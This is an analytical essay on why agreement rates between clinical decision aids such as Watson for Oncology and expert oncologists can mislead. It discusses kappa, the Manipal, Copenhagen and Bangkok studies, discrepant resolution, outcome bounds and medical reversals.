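Turning a patient's file into the aid's input takes judgment. According to Liu and colleagues, Watson would not continue until an oncologist had stated whether the patient could have radical surgery or radiotherapy and would tolerate it. A person who knows that the patient had surgery will naturally say yes, and that answer steers the program toward the treatment in the record. Liu's and Tian's teams therefore gave the job to senior physicians who did not know which treatment the patient had received. In Kim and colleagues' study, the tumor board entered the data itself. Choi and colleagues used one oncology fellow, and the Bangkok team used two nurses, with an oncologist checking their entries.

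Even careful data entry can produce a mismatch that has little to do with the quality of the advice. Zhou and colleagues describe a colon cancer patient whose blood test suggested poor kidney function, which led Watson to rule out a standard drug combination. The board suspected a temporary problem, repeated the test a week later, got a better result and gave the combination. Watson and the board might have agreed if someone had entered the later result. In Liu's study, a lung cancer patient also had active tuberculosis, which Watson did not take into account. The doctors treated the tuberculosis first because chemotherapy could have made it spread fatally.

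### Agreement by chance

An aid and an expert who both usually choose the same common treatment will often agree, even if neither considers the individual patient. The simplest check is to calculate how often an aid would match the experts if it always recommended the most common treatment. Sesen and colleagues' statistics for the Lung Cancer Assistant imply that surgery alone was the recorded plan for roughly 57% of the 4,020 patients, so always recommending surgery alone would have matched about as often as the program's 84 rules did.

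Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. Its formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the rate expected if the aid and the experts each kept their own overall proportions of treatments but handed them out without regard to the patient. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Take the invented hospital from the first section, where an aid matched the tumor board for 170 of 200 patients, and suppose the choices fell like this:

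| | Aid: tablets alone | Aid: chemotherapy and tablets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board: tablets alone | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| Board: chemotherapy and tablets | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The observed agreement is 170/200, or 0.85. The aid and the board each chose tablets alone for 80% of patients, so by chance they would agree on tablets in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of cases and on chemotherapy in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which makes p_e 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. An aid that always recommended tablets alone would agree with the board on 80% of patients, only five points less, but its kappa would be 0. In the table, the aid recommended chemotherapy for only 25 of the 40 patients for whom the board chose it.

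For the Lung Cancer Assistant, kappa was 0.36 for the rules and 0.09 for the probabilistic model. So the rules followed differences between patients, unlike the note that always recommends surgery, which has about the same agreement rate.

Kappa can mislead too, especially when nearly all cases fall into one category. Kim and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.255, but it measured agreement on whether Watson and the board had each followed American guidelines, not on whether they had chosen the same treatment. The board followed the guidelines for 67 of 69 patients and Watson, counting amber, for 64. These counts give a kappa of 0.255 if both departed from the guidelines for exactly one patient. If there had been no such patient, kappa would have been −0.04, and with two it would have been 0.55. Kappa is of very little use when one patient can change it this much, and the table of counts is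 more informative.

### Why long lists match more often

Kappa in this form assumes that each side gives one answer per patient. Watson often gave several, and a longer list has more chances to contain the doctors' choice. Suppose there are six reasonable drug combinations for some cancer and doctors use them equally often. An aid that picks one at random will match 17% of the time, one that lists three at random will match 50%, and one that lists all six will always match. Longer lists may explain some of the jump from 41.5% to 87.7% in Choi and colleagues' study, but we can't tell how much without knowing how long the lists were.

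Researchers can fairly easily check how much of the agreement comes from the length of the lists. They can count how often each patient's list includes the board's decision for a different patient, chosen at random from those with the same cancer and stage. If the lists include the decision 87% of the time for the right patient and 80% for the wrong one, most of the agreement comes from length.

### What a report has to state

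Tian and colleagues' paper can yield four different rates because it gives the counts behind the main one. A reader who wants to interpret an agreement rate needs:

- the number of eligible cases, and how many the researchers left out for each reason
- the match rule, with separate counts for each category of match and miss
- how many treatments the aid listed per case
- who entered the data, and whether they knew the treatment the patient had received
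- a table of the aid's choices against the experts', or at least the share of patients who received the commonest treatment
- the version of the aid and the dates of the experts' decisions.

The dates of the cases can affect the agreement rate and are easy to overlook. Wu and colleagues describe a Korean study of 656 colon cancer patients in which Watson's recommendations matched the doctors' choices in 64.2% of metastatic cases from before the national insurer began paying for biologic drugs, and in 20.3% of those from afterwards. The doctors had switched to the new drugs while the program still ranked the older chemotherapy first, so a single rate for the whole period would have hidden the drop.

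## Choosing the experts and reviewing the disagreements

Evaluators have to decide whose choices the aid should match. Some use a tumor board, others individual doctors or a national guideline, and the same program can agree well with one and poorly with another. Evaluators also have to decide whether to count disagreements as misses or ask the experts to review those cases again. In the best-known study of Watson for Oncology, a second review raised the agreement rate by 20 percentage points.

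### The Copenhagen pilot

Rigshospitalet, Denmark's leading hospital, dropped Watson for Oncology after a 2017 pilot. Its oncologists ran 31 virtual patients through the program and compared its advice with the treatments they would have used themselves. About 30% of the recommendations matched Danish best practice, about 30% were somewhat similar, and about 30% were completely different. Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020) describe the pilot in *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system*, drawing on interviews with Danish doctors and administrators and with IBM representatives.

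One of the doctors also divided the cases into thirds, but called the advice in the worst third "seriously flawed". This is a stronger criticism than "completely different", since advice can depart from Danish practice without being bad. The sample is also small. If the program matched the doctors on ten of 31 patients, its true agreement rate could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half.

The oncologists and IBM's team attributed the low rate to two main causes. The program followed American guidelines, which differ from those of Danish expert panels, and gave more weight to American studies. The doctor said that these included "studies we completely discard in Europe". The Danish oncologists trusted Nordic research more because the Nordic countries keep cancer registries that cover everyone and the United States does not.

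A complete registry makes a study more representative of Danish patients. But it records only the treatment each patient received, so it can't easily show how they would have done on another one. A good American trial may be better evidence for that. The pilot therefore found a real dispute about which studies to believe. Because the Danish doctors' choices were the reference decisions, the agreement rate counted the whole dispute as a failure of the program.

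### Scoring a program against its teachers

If the same pilot had taken place at Memorial Sloan Kettering, Watson would almost certainly have scored much higher, because the doctors there had trained it on their own preferences. A high score would have shown that Watson had learned those preferences, but not that the treatments they favored were right. Tupasela and Di Nucci describe the hospital's choices as a de facto "ground truth" that IBM never checked against other standards of treatment.

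Testing the program at another hospital only partly solves this. Oncologists in many countries read the same journals and follow similar guidelines, so they may share the trainers' mistakes as well as their knowledge. The agreement rate will tend to be lower at hospitals whose doctors have less in common with the trainers, whichever group gives better treatment.

Judging a decision aid by its agreement with experts can easily become circular. *A systematic review of concordance studies using Watson for Oncology* (Draulis, Rhee and colleagues, 2020), written by IBM staff, collected nine breast cancer studies covering 4,427 patients. Watson agreed with tumor boards in 90.7% of cases and with individual clinicians in 59.9%. The reviewers thought the likely reason was that boards, like Watson, keep closer to evidence and guidelines, and they saw a role for decision aids in this difference. They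 also took the overall agreement as a sign that Watson performed comparably with experts. This reasoning is circular because it uses agreement between Watson and doctors to judge both.

The gap between boards and clinicians is also smaller than it looks. Somashekhar's group in India supplied 1,258 of the 1,528 patients in the tumor board studies, and one Chinese study supplied 1,997 of the 2,899 in the others. Without those patients, the boards' rate of agreement with Watson falls to a little over 82% and the individual clinicians' rises to 71%. Boards may well make better decisions than doctors working alone, but agreement with Watson can't show that.

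### Why a better aid can score lower

Tupasela and Di Nucci set out four hypothetical situations. When the aid and the doctors agree, both may have chosen the best treatment, or both a poor one. If both chose a poor one, their agreement gives the doctors a false sense of security and the developers no reason to correct the program. When they disagree, either the doctors' treatment or the aid's may be better. IBM hoped to sell a program that was right when the doctors were wrong, but those cases lower its agreement rate. As Di Nucci and colleagues put it, an aid that outperforms experts must by definition disagree with them some of the time.

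Suppose a cancer has two treatments, and for each patient one is better than the other. If experts pick the better treatment for 80 patients in 100, a perfect aid agrees with them on those 80 and disagrees on the other 20. The experts' errors therefore lower the aid's agreement rate to 80%.

Now take an aid that is right for 90 patients, and suppose its mistakes have nothing to do with the experts' mistakes. It will be right for 72 of the 80 patients whom the experts got right. It will be wrong for two of the 20 whom they got wrong, and since there are only two treatments, those two count as matches as well. Its agreement rate is 74%. In general, if the experts are right with probability p and the aid with probability a, then

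agreement rate = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

The first product covers the patients for whom both are right and the second covers those for whom both are wrong.

| Aid | Patients given the better treatment (of 100) | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100 | 80% |
| Better than the experts | 90 | 74% |
| As good as the experts, with unrelated mistakes | 80 | 68% |
| Exact copy of the experts | 80 | 100% |

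A hospital that bought the aid with the highest agreement rate would get the copy, and its patients would be treated exactly as before.

If experts are right 80% of the time, the formula can't give an agreement rate above 80%, however good the aid is. So when an aid reaches 93%, either the experts are right at least 93% of the time or the aid shares some of their mistakes, as one would expect of a program that oncologists trained. Readers can't tell which from the rate alone.

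The model ignores that real patients often have more than two options and that, for some patients, two treatments are equally good. It also ignores shared errors. Some cases are hard for everyone, so even an aid that no oncologist had trained would make some of the same errors as the experts, which would raise its agreement rate without helping any patient. No one knows how often tumor boards choose the better treatment, and 80% is only an illustration. But the experts in the MYCIN study agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time, so it would be optimistic to assume that experts are nearly always right.

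### The second review at Manipal

The 90% figure that IBM promoted in 2016 came from the Manipal hospital group's cancer center in Bengaluru, India. Its tumor board, a group of 12 to 15 specialists, had recommended treatments for 638 breast cancers over the previous three years. In 2016 the researchers put the same cases through Watson and counted a match if Watson rated the board's choice green or amber. According to The Hospitalist, which reported the presentation in San Antonio, Watson and the board agreed in 73% of cases.

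The researchers then asked the board to review the disagreement cases again. The agreement rate rose to 90% when measured against the board's new decisions, or 574 of the 638 cases according to HMP Global Learning Network. The rate was 93% in the full paper, published in 2018.

The 90% headline figure was higher than the rates in the press for either group of patients because those rates came from before the second review and the headline figure from after it. The Hospitalist reported matches in 79% of 514 cases in which the cancer had not spread and 46% of 124 in which it had, which together make about 463 matches, or 73% of the total.

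A second review made sense because some of the board's decisions dated from 2014, while Watson gave its advice in 2016, when there were new drugs and guidelines. Comparing the two directly would have counted newer treatments against the program. In *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018) say they wanted to account for treatments that had not been available earlier. They also call the review blinded, which presumably means that the board did not see Watson's answers.

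But they state that the board reviewed again only the cases "in which there was not agreement". A disagreement could become a match, but an original match remained a match whatever the board would have said in 2016. The rate could therefore rise or stay the same, but not fall.

The initial agreement rate of 73% works out to about 466 matches and 172 disagreements. The second review raised the rate to 93%, or about 593 matches, so it turned about 127 of the disagreements into matches. The table shows what the final rate would have been if the board had also reviewed the 466 original matches and some of them had become disagreements.

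| Original matches lost on review | Final matches (of 638) | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (as the researchers assumed) | 593 | 93% |
| 5% (23 cases) | 570 | 89% |
| 10% (47 cases) | 546 | 86% |
| 20% (93 cases) | 500 | 78% |
| 27% (127 cases) | 466 | 73% |

The share of lost matches was probably below 27%. If a treatment from 2014 had become outdated by 2016, an up-to-date program would not have listed it, and the case would already have been among the disagreements. This is the best argument for not reviewing the matches, but it assumes that Watson was up to date, which is one of the things the study should have tested.

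IBM nevertheless claimed that the study had shown this. Its deputy chief health officer, presumably Norden, wrote in *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care* that the rise from 73% to 90% showed that Watson had "stayed up-to-speed with the science". But if the board had given a patient an older drug in 2014, and Watson still recommended it in 2016 when the board preferred a newer one, Watson would have fallen behind and the case would still have counted as a match, because nobody looked at it again. Watson had fallen behind in just this way in the Korean study of colon cancer.

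Some of the rise was probably still genuine. The board's choice was green in 46% of cases before the second review and 62% afterwards, so about 100 of the 127 new matches were treatments that Watson actually recommended. If the board had changed its mind at random, it probably would not have chosen those treatments so often. New drugs and guidelines are the obvious explanation. Another is that the hospital had by then adopted Watson for everyday use, so board members may have learned which treatments it tended to recommend. Blinding would not prevent that.

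Norden, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, had told IBM's managers that the design of its agreement studies made negative findings unlikely. He may have meant another feature of the design, but a review that can only raise the agreement rate fits his description.

### Discrepant resolution

Laboratory scientists have long known this problem as discrepant resolution. They compare a new test with an older, imperfect one, then use a third method to decide which result is correct, but only on the samples where the two disagree. Whenever the third method agrees with the new test, the new test's score goes up. Mistakes that both tests make go undetected.

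Reviewing only the disagreements can raise the agreement rate even of an aid that chooses at random. Suppose an aid tosses a coin to choose between two treatments for each of 200 patients. It will match the tumor board on about 100 of them. Suppose also that the board changes its mind on a quarter of the cases whenever it reviews them. If it reviews only the 100 disagreements, 25 become matches and the aid's agreement rate rises to 62.5%. Reviewing the remaining 75 disagreements once more would bring it to about 72%. But if the board reviewed all 200 patients, it would lose 25 matches as well as gaining 25, and the rate would stay at 50%.

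The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives discrepant resolution special attention. Its nonbinding recommendations cover tests with two possible results, such as positive and negative, rather than treatment advice, but the reasoning applies to both. Two sources of bias prompted the guidance: errors in the reference standard, and use of the new test's own results to establish who has the disease. The Manipal study had both, because the board could be wrong and Watson's answers determined which of the board's decisions were open to revision.

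The FDA also warns that two tests can agree and both be wrong, and that when they disagree, the new one isn't necessarily at fault. If no reference standard exists and nobody can construct one, it wants manufacturers to avoid describing the results as accuracy, publish the full table of results and report agreement separately for positive and negative results. For the invented hospital of the previous section, the two rates would be 62.5% for chemotherapy and 91% for tablets alone. The overall rate of 85% does not show that the aid is much weaker on the patients who need a decision about chemotherapy.

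Sometimes a reference standard exists but is too expensive to use on everyone. The FDA suggests applying it to all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then adjusting the estimates for the sampling. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits this approach to Meier in 1998. Calculating the estimates and their margins of error is not trivial, and the paper proposes a method, which nobody had documented before.

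Manipal's researchers could have done something similar with little extra work. They could have picked 100 of the 466 original matches at random, mixed them with the 172 disagreement cases and given all 272 to the board without saying which was which. If eight of the 100 had become disagreements, the estimate for all 466 would be about 37, and the agreement rate would be 87%. Because the sample is small, the plausible range would be about 82% to 90%. Mixing the cases would also keep the board from guessing that it had disagreed with the program on every case it reviewed.

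### Other objections to the Manipal study

Enrico Coiera (2018), who wrote a textbook on health informatics, criticized the second review soon after the paper came out. In *Journal Review*, posted on Twitter, he gave the review he would have written if the journal had asked him. He thought the study was inadvertently "rigged" against finding any fall in agreement, and that 73% was the only figure a reader could reasonably use. He would have asked the researchers to repeat the study with every case open to reconsideration.

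He is right about the 93%, but the 73% is also flawed because it compares decisions from as early as 2014 with advice from 2016, so some changes in medicine count as failures of the program. A full review would most likely have given a rate between the two.

Several of Coiera's other objections concern how the program's answers were produced. Two senior oncology fellows read the patients' files, picked out the facts that Watson needed and typed them in. The researchers did not check whether the two would have entered the same case the same way, for example by giving both of them some of the same files and calculating kappa. Coiera suspected that finding and interpreting the facts was the hard part, and that the fellows had done it, leaving Watson the easier job of classifying the result. If so, a hospital with less experienced staff might get worse advice from the same software.

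The paper also contained no example of the information entered or the recommendation produced, though an online appendix gave some detail. Without such an example, another team can't repeat the study properly. Tupasela and Di Nucci found the same problem when they compared studies from different countries. The Danish oncologists reported entering 17 facts about each patient, while a Korean team entered 13. Many papers also omitted which version of the program they had tested.

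The researchers also left out four rare types of breast cancer because IBM had not trained Watson on them, and Coiera thought the abstract should have said so. All the patients came from one hospital, and he could not tell whether its mix of cases was typical. The researchers found lower agreement for stage I and stage IV cancers than for stages II and III, and for most groups of older patients than for those under 45. Coiera advised caution about these differences because the researchers had not designed the study to compare such groups. He suggested that doctors may hold back from aggressive treatment in older patients with other illnesses, and that the program may take less account of this.

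To correct for the advantage of long lists, Coiera proposed reporting how far down the list the board's choice usually came, as researchers do when they evaluate search engines. A program that ranks the board's choice first or second gives much more useful advice than one that ranks it tenth.

Somashekhar and colleagues concluded that the program might be especially helpful at centers with few breast cancer specialists. Some of the Danish doctors, who had found it disappointing for themselves, also thought it might suit departments with less expertise. Coiera did not accept Somashekhar and colleagues' conclusion, because their study had no evidence on how the program's advice changed doctors' decisions or how those changes affected patients. Doctors at a center with few specialists are also less able to notice when the advice is wrong.

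The Manipal team was more careful about the disagreements. In a passage that Di Nucci and colleagues quote, the team says that a mismatch does not show whether the board or Watson was correct, and that there is no gold standard beyond expert opinion, which varies a great deal. The same uncertainty applies to the matches, but the paper's conclusion depends on them.

### A blinded panel in Bangkok

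In the Manipal study, the board decided the disagreement cases again, and the researchers counted how many of its new decisions matched Watson. At Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, Suwanvecho and colleagues instead showed a panel of oncologists both treatments and asked whether each was acceptable and which was better.

The design has a lot in common with the 1979 evaluation of MYCIN, whose creator, Edward Shortliffe, was an author of both the Bangkok study and the Manipal paper. Research staff selected patients whom the hospital had treated between January 2017 and July 2018, before the doctors could have seen Watson's advice on them. They paired each hospital treatment with one of Watson's green options. If the two were identical, they only recorded the match. Otherwise they coded the treatments to hide their origin and gave the pairs in random order to four oncologists with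 10 to 45 years of practice, who rated each pair by consensus.

Of the 313 pairs, 166 were identical and the other 147 went to the panel. The table shows how the panel judged them. "Favored" means the panel either preferred that treatment or found only that one acceptable.

| Cancer | Pairs | Identical | Panel favored the hospital | Panel favored Watson | Equally acceptable, or neither acceptable |
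|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 126 | 44 (35%) | 23 | 26 | 33 |
| Lung | 88 | 48 (55%) | 24 | 10 | 6 |
| Colon | 70 | 54 (77%) | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| Rectal | 29 | 20 (69%) | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| All | 313 | 166 (53%) | 61 | 37 | 49 |

The results by cancer type illustrate what agreement rates leave out. Watson and the hospital's doctors chose identical treatments least often for breast cancer and most often for colon cancer. Yet when they differed on breast cancer, the panel favored Watson slightly more often than the doctors. On colon cancer, it favored the doctors in 11 cases and Watson in one. The colon numbers are small, but a hospital that looked only at the agreement rates would have put the most trust in Watson's dissenting advice on colon cancer, which the panel rated lowest.

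The panel recorded its reasons for some of its choices. For one patient with advanced lung cancer, it preferred Watson's drug, osimertinib, to the hospital's gefitinib because it thought osimertinib more effective. It thought another such patient, a 70-year-old who had received only palliative radiation, should have had the chemotherapy that Watson recommended. But it rejected Watson's chemotherapy for a 75-year-old as too toxic at that age. It also rejected bevacizumab for a lung cancer patient because of the risk of bleeding and the cost. Watson had recommended the same drug for the bleeding man in Norden's slides.

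If identical treatments count as acceptable, Watson's option was acceptable in 238 of the 313 pairs (76%) and the hospital's in 266 (85%). This comparison measures the doctors' errors as well as the program's. An earlier study at the same hospital had reported 83% agreement, with amber options included, but nobody could tell from that figure whether Watson or the doctors had made the better choice in the other 17%.

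Like Manipal's board, the Bangkok panel never reviewed the cases in which Watson and the doctors had agreed. It judged the hospital's treatment unacceptable in 47 of the 147 pairs it reviewed, so it would probably have rejected some of the 166 identical treatments too. If it had rejected a tenth of them, Watson's score would have dropped to 71% and the hospital's to 80%. The nine-point gap would have stayed the same, because each rejection would have counted against both sides. At Manipal, by contrast, leaving out the cases of agreement could only favor Watson.

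The panel's standard is a more serious limitation. The panel defined "acceptable" as complying with Bumrungrad's own practice, and all four oncologists worked there. A treatment that was better than the hospital's usual one but unfamiliar could fail. This probably lowered Watson's score, although leaving out the cases in which it offered several green options and none matched probably raised it. The panel also met after the hospital approved the study in January 2019, and medicine had advanced by then. The panel judged both treatments for one rectal cancer patient out of date.

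Several authors worked for IBM, which paid for the study. This matters less than it might, because the blinding made it hard for the panel to favor either side deliberately, and the result was not especially flattering to Watson. Outside judges, like those in the MYCIN study, would still have been better, because they would not have shared local practices with the doctors whose choices they were grading.

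## Working out what an agreement rate proves

The Bangkok panel compared the two treatments in each disagreement. Most hospitals that are thinking of buying a decision aid have only an agreement rate, and getting from there to a benefit for patients takes an argument like this:

1. The experts choose good treatments.
2. The aid chooses the same treatment as the experts for most patients.
3. It will still do so at the hospital that buys it.
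4. For the other patients, its advice does no serious harm.
5. So patients whose doctors follow the aid will do as well as the experts' patients, or better.

An agreement study tests only the second premise. Even if all four premises are true, the words "or better" don't follow, because the aid can do better than the experts only where it disagrees with them, and harmless disagreement is not an improvement. Without those words the argument is reasonable. It doesn't need the claim that the experts choose well, since an aid that copies bad doctors gets the same results as they do. That claim matters when a seller says that patients will do well, rather than just as well as they would under these experts.

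### How far the results can differ

One firm conclusion does follow from matching. Give each patient an outcome between 0 and 1, such as 1 for being alive after five years and 0 for having died. Let Y(experts) be the patient's outcome on the experts' treatment and Y(aid) the outcome on the aid's. If the two treatments are identical, Y(aid) equals Y(experts) and the difference is 0. If they are not, the difference is somewhere between −1 and 1. Averaging over all patients, with d as the share of disagreement cases, gives

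−d ≤ average Y(aid) − average Y(experts) ≤ d

So the aid's average outcome differs from the experts' by at most the disagreement rate.

Suppose an aid chooses the same treatment as the experts for 930 of 1,000 patients, an agreement rate of 93%. Every patient received the treatment the experts chose, and 800 survived. If the doctors had followed the aid instead, between 730 and 870 would have survived.

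The hospital's records can narrow this range. If 40 of the 800 survivors were among the 70 disagreement cases, the other 760 had the treatment that the aid recommended and would have survived under the aid too. Anywhere from none to all of the 70 could have survived on the aid's treatment. Between 760 and 830 patients would therefore have survived under the aid, which is at most 40 fewer or 30 more than under the experts.

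This reasoning assumes that doctors follow the aid's advice, that a treatment works equally well whoever recommends it, and that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome. It also applies only to the outcome used in the calculation, so an aid could leave survival unchanged and still give many patients worse side effects. The bound grows in proportion to the range of the outcome. If the outcome is years of life, up to a maximum of 20, a 7% disagreement rate allows an average difference of up to 1.4 years per patient.

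The true difference is usually much smaller than the bound. It equals the disagreement rate multiplied by the average difference in outcome among the disagreement cases. If the aid's treatment would have lowered survival by ten percentage points among the 70 patients in the disagreement cases, following the aid would have led to seven more deaths per 1,000 patients. An agreement study measures the disagreement rate but not the difference in outcome.

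### When a match only means "on the list"

The bound holds only if matched patients get identical treatment, which the loose match rule does not guarantee. Suppose Watson lists tablets alone in green and chemotherapy with tablets in amber, and the tumor board chose chemotherapy with tablets. Evaluators record a match, but a doctor who follows the program's first recommendation will give tablets alone. The patient's outcome may then differ from what it would have been under the board's choice, even though the case counts as an agreement.

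In the published Manipal study, 93% of the board's choices were green or amber, but only 62% were green. Even if each green category had held a single treatment, doctors who followed the green recommendations would have given the board's treatment to only 62% of patients, so the bound would be 38 points instead of 7. If 80% of patients survived under the board, survival under the program could be anywhere from 42% to 100%, a range too wide to be useful. The bound is wider still where the green category held several treatments.

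About 127 of the Manipal cases became matches because the board changed its mind in the second review. Any survival records for those patients presumably reflect the board's original choice, so they can't show how the patients would have fared on the treatment the board chose later.

Partial matches weaken the bound in the same way. The guideline rules of the Lung Cancer Assistant had 57% exact matches, or 79% including partial ones, so the bound is 43 points, not 21.

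Doctors probably don't choose from a list at random, and a specialist probably tends to pick the treatment he would have chosen anyway. But in that case the list has little effect on his patients. Evaluators can get a usable bound by scoring only the aid's first choice. They can also let doctors choose with the list in front of them and compare their final choices with the experts'.

### Equal rates, unequal harm

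Even with exact matches, the agreement rate counts every disagreement equally. The table shows how much this can matter, using three hypothetical aids for the same 1,000 patients, 800 of whom survived on the experts' treatment.

| Aid | Agreement rate | Advice in the disagreement cases | Survivors among the disagreement cases, experts | Survivors among the disagreement cases, aid | All survivors under the aid |
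|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | A different drug that works equally well | 40 of 70 | 40 of 70 | 800 |
| B | 93% | Strong chemotherapy for patients too frail for it | 40 of 70 | 15 of 70 | 775 |
| C | 80% | A different drug that works equally well | 150 of 200 | 150 of 200 | 800 |

A hospital that ranked the aids by agreement rate would rate B equal to A and well above C, even though 25 more patients would die under B than under either A or C.

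The best reply is that many real disagreements are between acceptable options. In Bangkok, Watson and the hospital disagreed on 47% of cases, too many for the bound to be useful. But the panel favored the hospital's treatment 61 times and Watson's 37 times, which suggests that following Watson would have led to a worse choice for a net of only about 24 of 313 patients.

Such a review can still miss rare dangers. If evaluators read the advice for 1,000 patients and find nothing dangerous, the true rate of dangerous advice could be as high as about three in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. An aid that advises on tens of thousands of patients could give dangerous advice to dozens of them, even though it gave none in the study.

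A second reply is that the doctor makes the final decision and can refuse bad advice. This safeguard works only if the doctor can recognize the advice as bad. That is a problem for the claim that decision aids help most where specialists are scarce, because doctors there may be less able to spot errors.

### Whether the rate carries over to another hospital

An agreement rate applies to the particular patients, experts and version of the aid that were studied. Watson's initial 73% at Manipal combined 79% agreement for cancers that had not spread with 46% for the fifth of patients whose cancer had. At a hospital where half the patients have cancer that has spread, the overall rate would be 62.5%, even if agreement for each type of cancer stayed the same.

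Some evidence suggests that overall rates can be stable within a single hospital. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) cites results for 590 patients in Thailand, where Watson agreed with doctors in 81% of past cases and 80% of new ones. The rates for individual cancers changed much more. Agreement fell from 82% to 71% for stomach cancer and from 79% to 63% for ovarian cancer, and rose from 56% to 78% for cervical cancer. With 590 patients spread over nine cancers, chance could explain these swings. Even so, a hospital that mostly treats ovarian cancer should not rely on the overall figure.

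Sellers could tell each hospital to measure the agreement rate on its own patients, which would take a few hundred recent cases. That is good advice for a hospital with specialists, but one without them would need outside experts to supply the decisions the aid is compared with.

### Whether the experts choose well

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if they had frequent extra heartbeats. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, so prescribing them seemed sensible. In *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, Maloney (1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them for various heart-rhythm problems.

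The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives. Its patients had survived a heart attack, had six or more extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. The investigators first gave each patient a drug and used a portable heart monitor to check whether it suppressed the extra beats. Only patients for whom it did were then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo in the main trial. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

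A decision aid that cardiologists trained in 1988 to prescribe encainide for these patients might have agreed with them every time. Its disagreement rate would be zero, so by the bound its patients would do exactly as well as the cardiologists' patients, but both groups would have been better off with no drug. The gap between the drug and placebo groups in CAST was under five percentage points, which is also less than the seven points the bound allows for an aid with 93% agreement.

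Not all cardiologists agreed with the practice. About half of the 252 who answered one American survey said they gave some kind of rhythm drug to patients like those in CAST. Their usual first choice was a beta blocker, a different type of drug that does improve survival after a heart attack. The Food and Drug Administration had not approved encainide or flecainide for patients without symptoms. An aid's agreement rate would have depended heavily on which cardiologists supplied the reference decisions.

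*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed every original article that a leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 articles that tested a practice already in use, 146 found it no better than a lesser treatment, a result the reviewers called a medical reversal. Another 138 reaffirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

The 40% reversal rate is not the chance that a given expert choice is wrong, because researchers tend to test practices they doubt and leading journals like surprising results. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, and Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, which covers cancer journals, found lower reversal rates. Both papers excluded any reversal that a later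 review of the evidence had contradicted.

| Count | Journals and years | Studies of established practice | Reversals | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | One journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Three general journals, 2003–2017 (one of them from 2011) | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Haslam and colleagues | Three cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

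The cancer figure is the best defense of the experts. Haslam and colleagues presented it more favorably, as 64 reversals among all 1,542 cancer trials, or only 4%, and took this to suggest that most cancer practice has evidence behind it. But two-thirds of those trials tested new treatments, which can't produce a reversal. A count of trials also doesn't cover untested practices, and most of the reversed practices had little research behind them when doctors adopted them.

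Doctors had been using the reversed cancer practices for a median of nine years before the trial that overturned them. During that time, an aid that recommended one of them would have matched the doctors who used it. For example, in 2016 American regulators approved olaratumab for sarcoma, a cancer of connective tissue, based on a small trial. Thousands of patients received it with an older drug, doxorubicin. In 2019 a larger trial found that adding olaratumab did not help patients live longer. An out-of-date aid that still recommended doxorubicin alone in 2017 would have agreed less often with oncologists who had adopted olaratumab, although its patients would have lived just as long.

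The doctors' decisions may still have been reasonable, since nobody could have known a trial's result before it took place. But a hospital that wants to know whether an aid will benefit patients has to allow for mistakes that the experts and the aid share.

### Agreement as a surrogate measure

CAST is also a famous warning about surrogate measures, because doctors had judged the drugs by the number of extra heartbeats.

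The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), published in the year that the investigators stopped the two drugs. A surrogate qualifies only if a valid test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of such methods, sets out his main condition, which is that the surrogate must capture the whole effect of the treatment on the outcome. In simplified form,

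P(death | surrogate, treatment) = P(death | surrogate)

which means that once we know a patient's surrogate, knowing the treatment as well tells us nothing more about the risk of death.

If extra heartbeats had met this condition, patients with the same number would have had the same risk of death whether or not they were taking encainide. The drug would then have lowered that risk by reducing the beats. It did not, so it must have affected survival in some other way. Maloney's editorial lists possible harms of rhythm drugs, including causing dangerous rhythms and making heart failure worse, neither of which counting extra beats could detect.

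We can apply Prentice's condition to decision aids by treating the choice of aid as the treatment and whether its advice matched the experts' as the surrogate. The condition then requires that, once we know whether the advice for a patient matched, her outlook doesn't depend on which aid gave it. This holds for exact matches, because any two aids that match the experts on a patient have recommended the same treatment. It fails for disagreements. In the table above, aids A and B both disagreed with the experts about 70 patients, of whom 40 survived under A but only 15 under B. Agreement is therefore a very poor surrogate for the unmatched patients, which is why the disagreement rate sets the size of the bound. With a loose match rule, agreement is an imperfect surrogate for the matched patients too.

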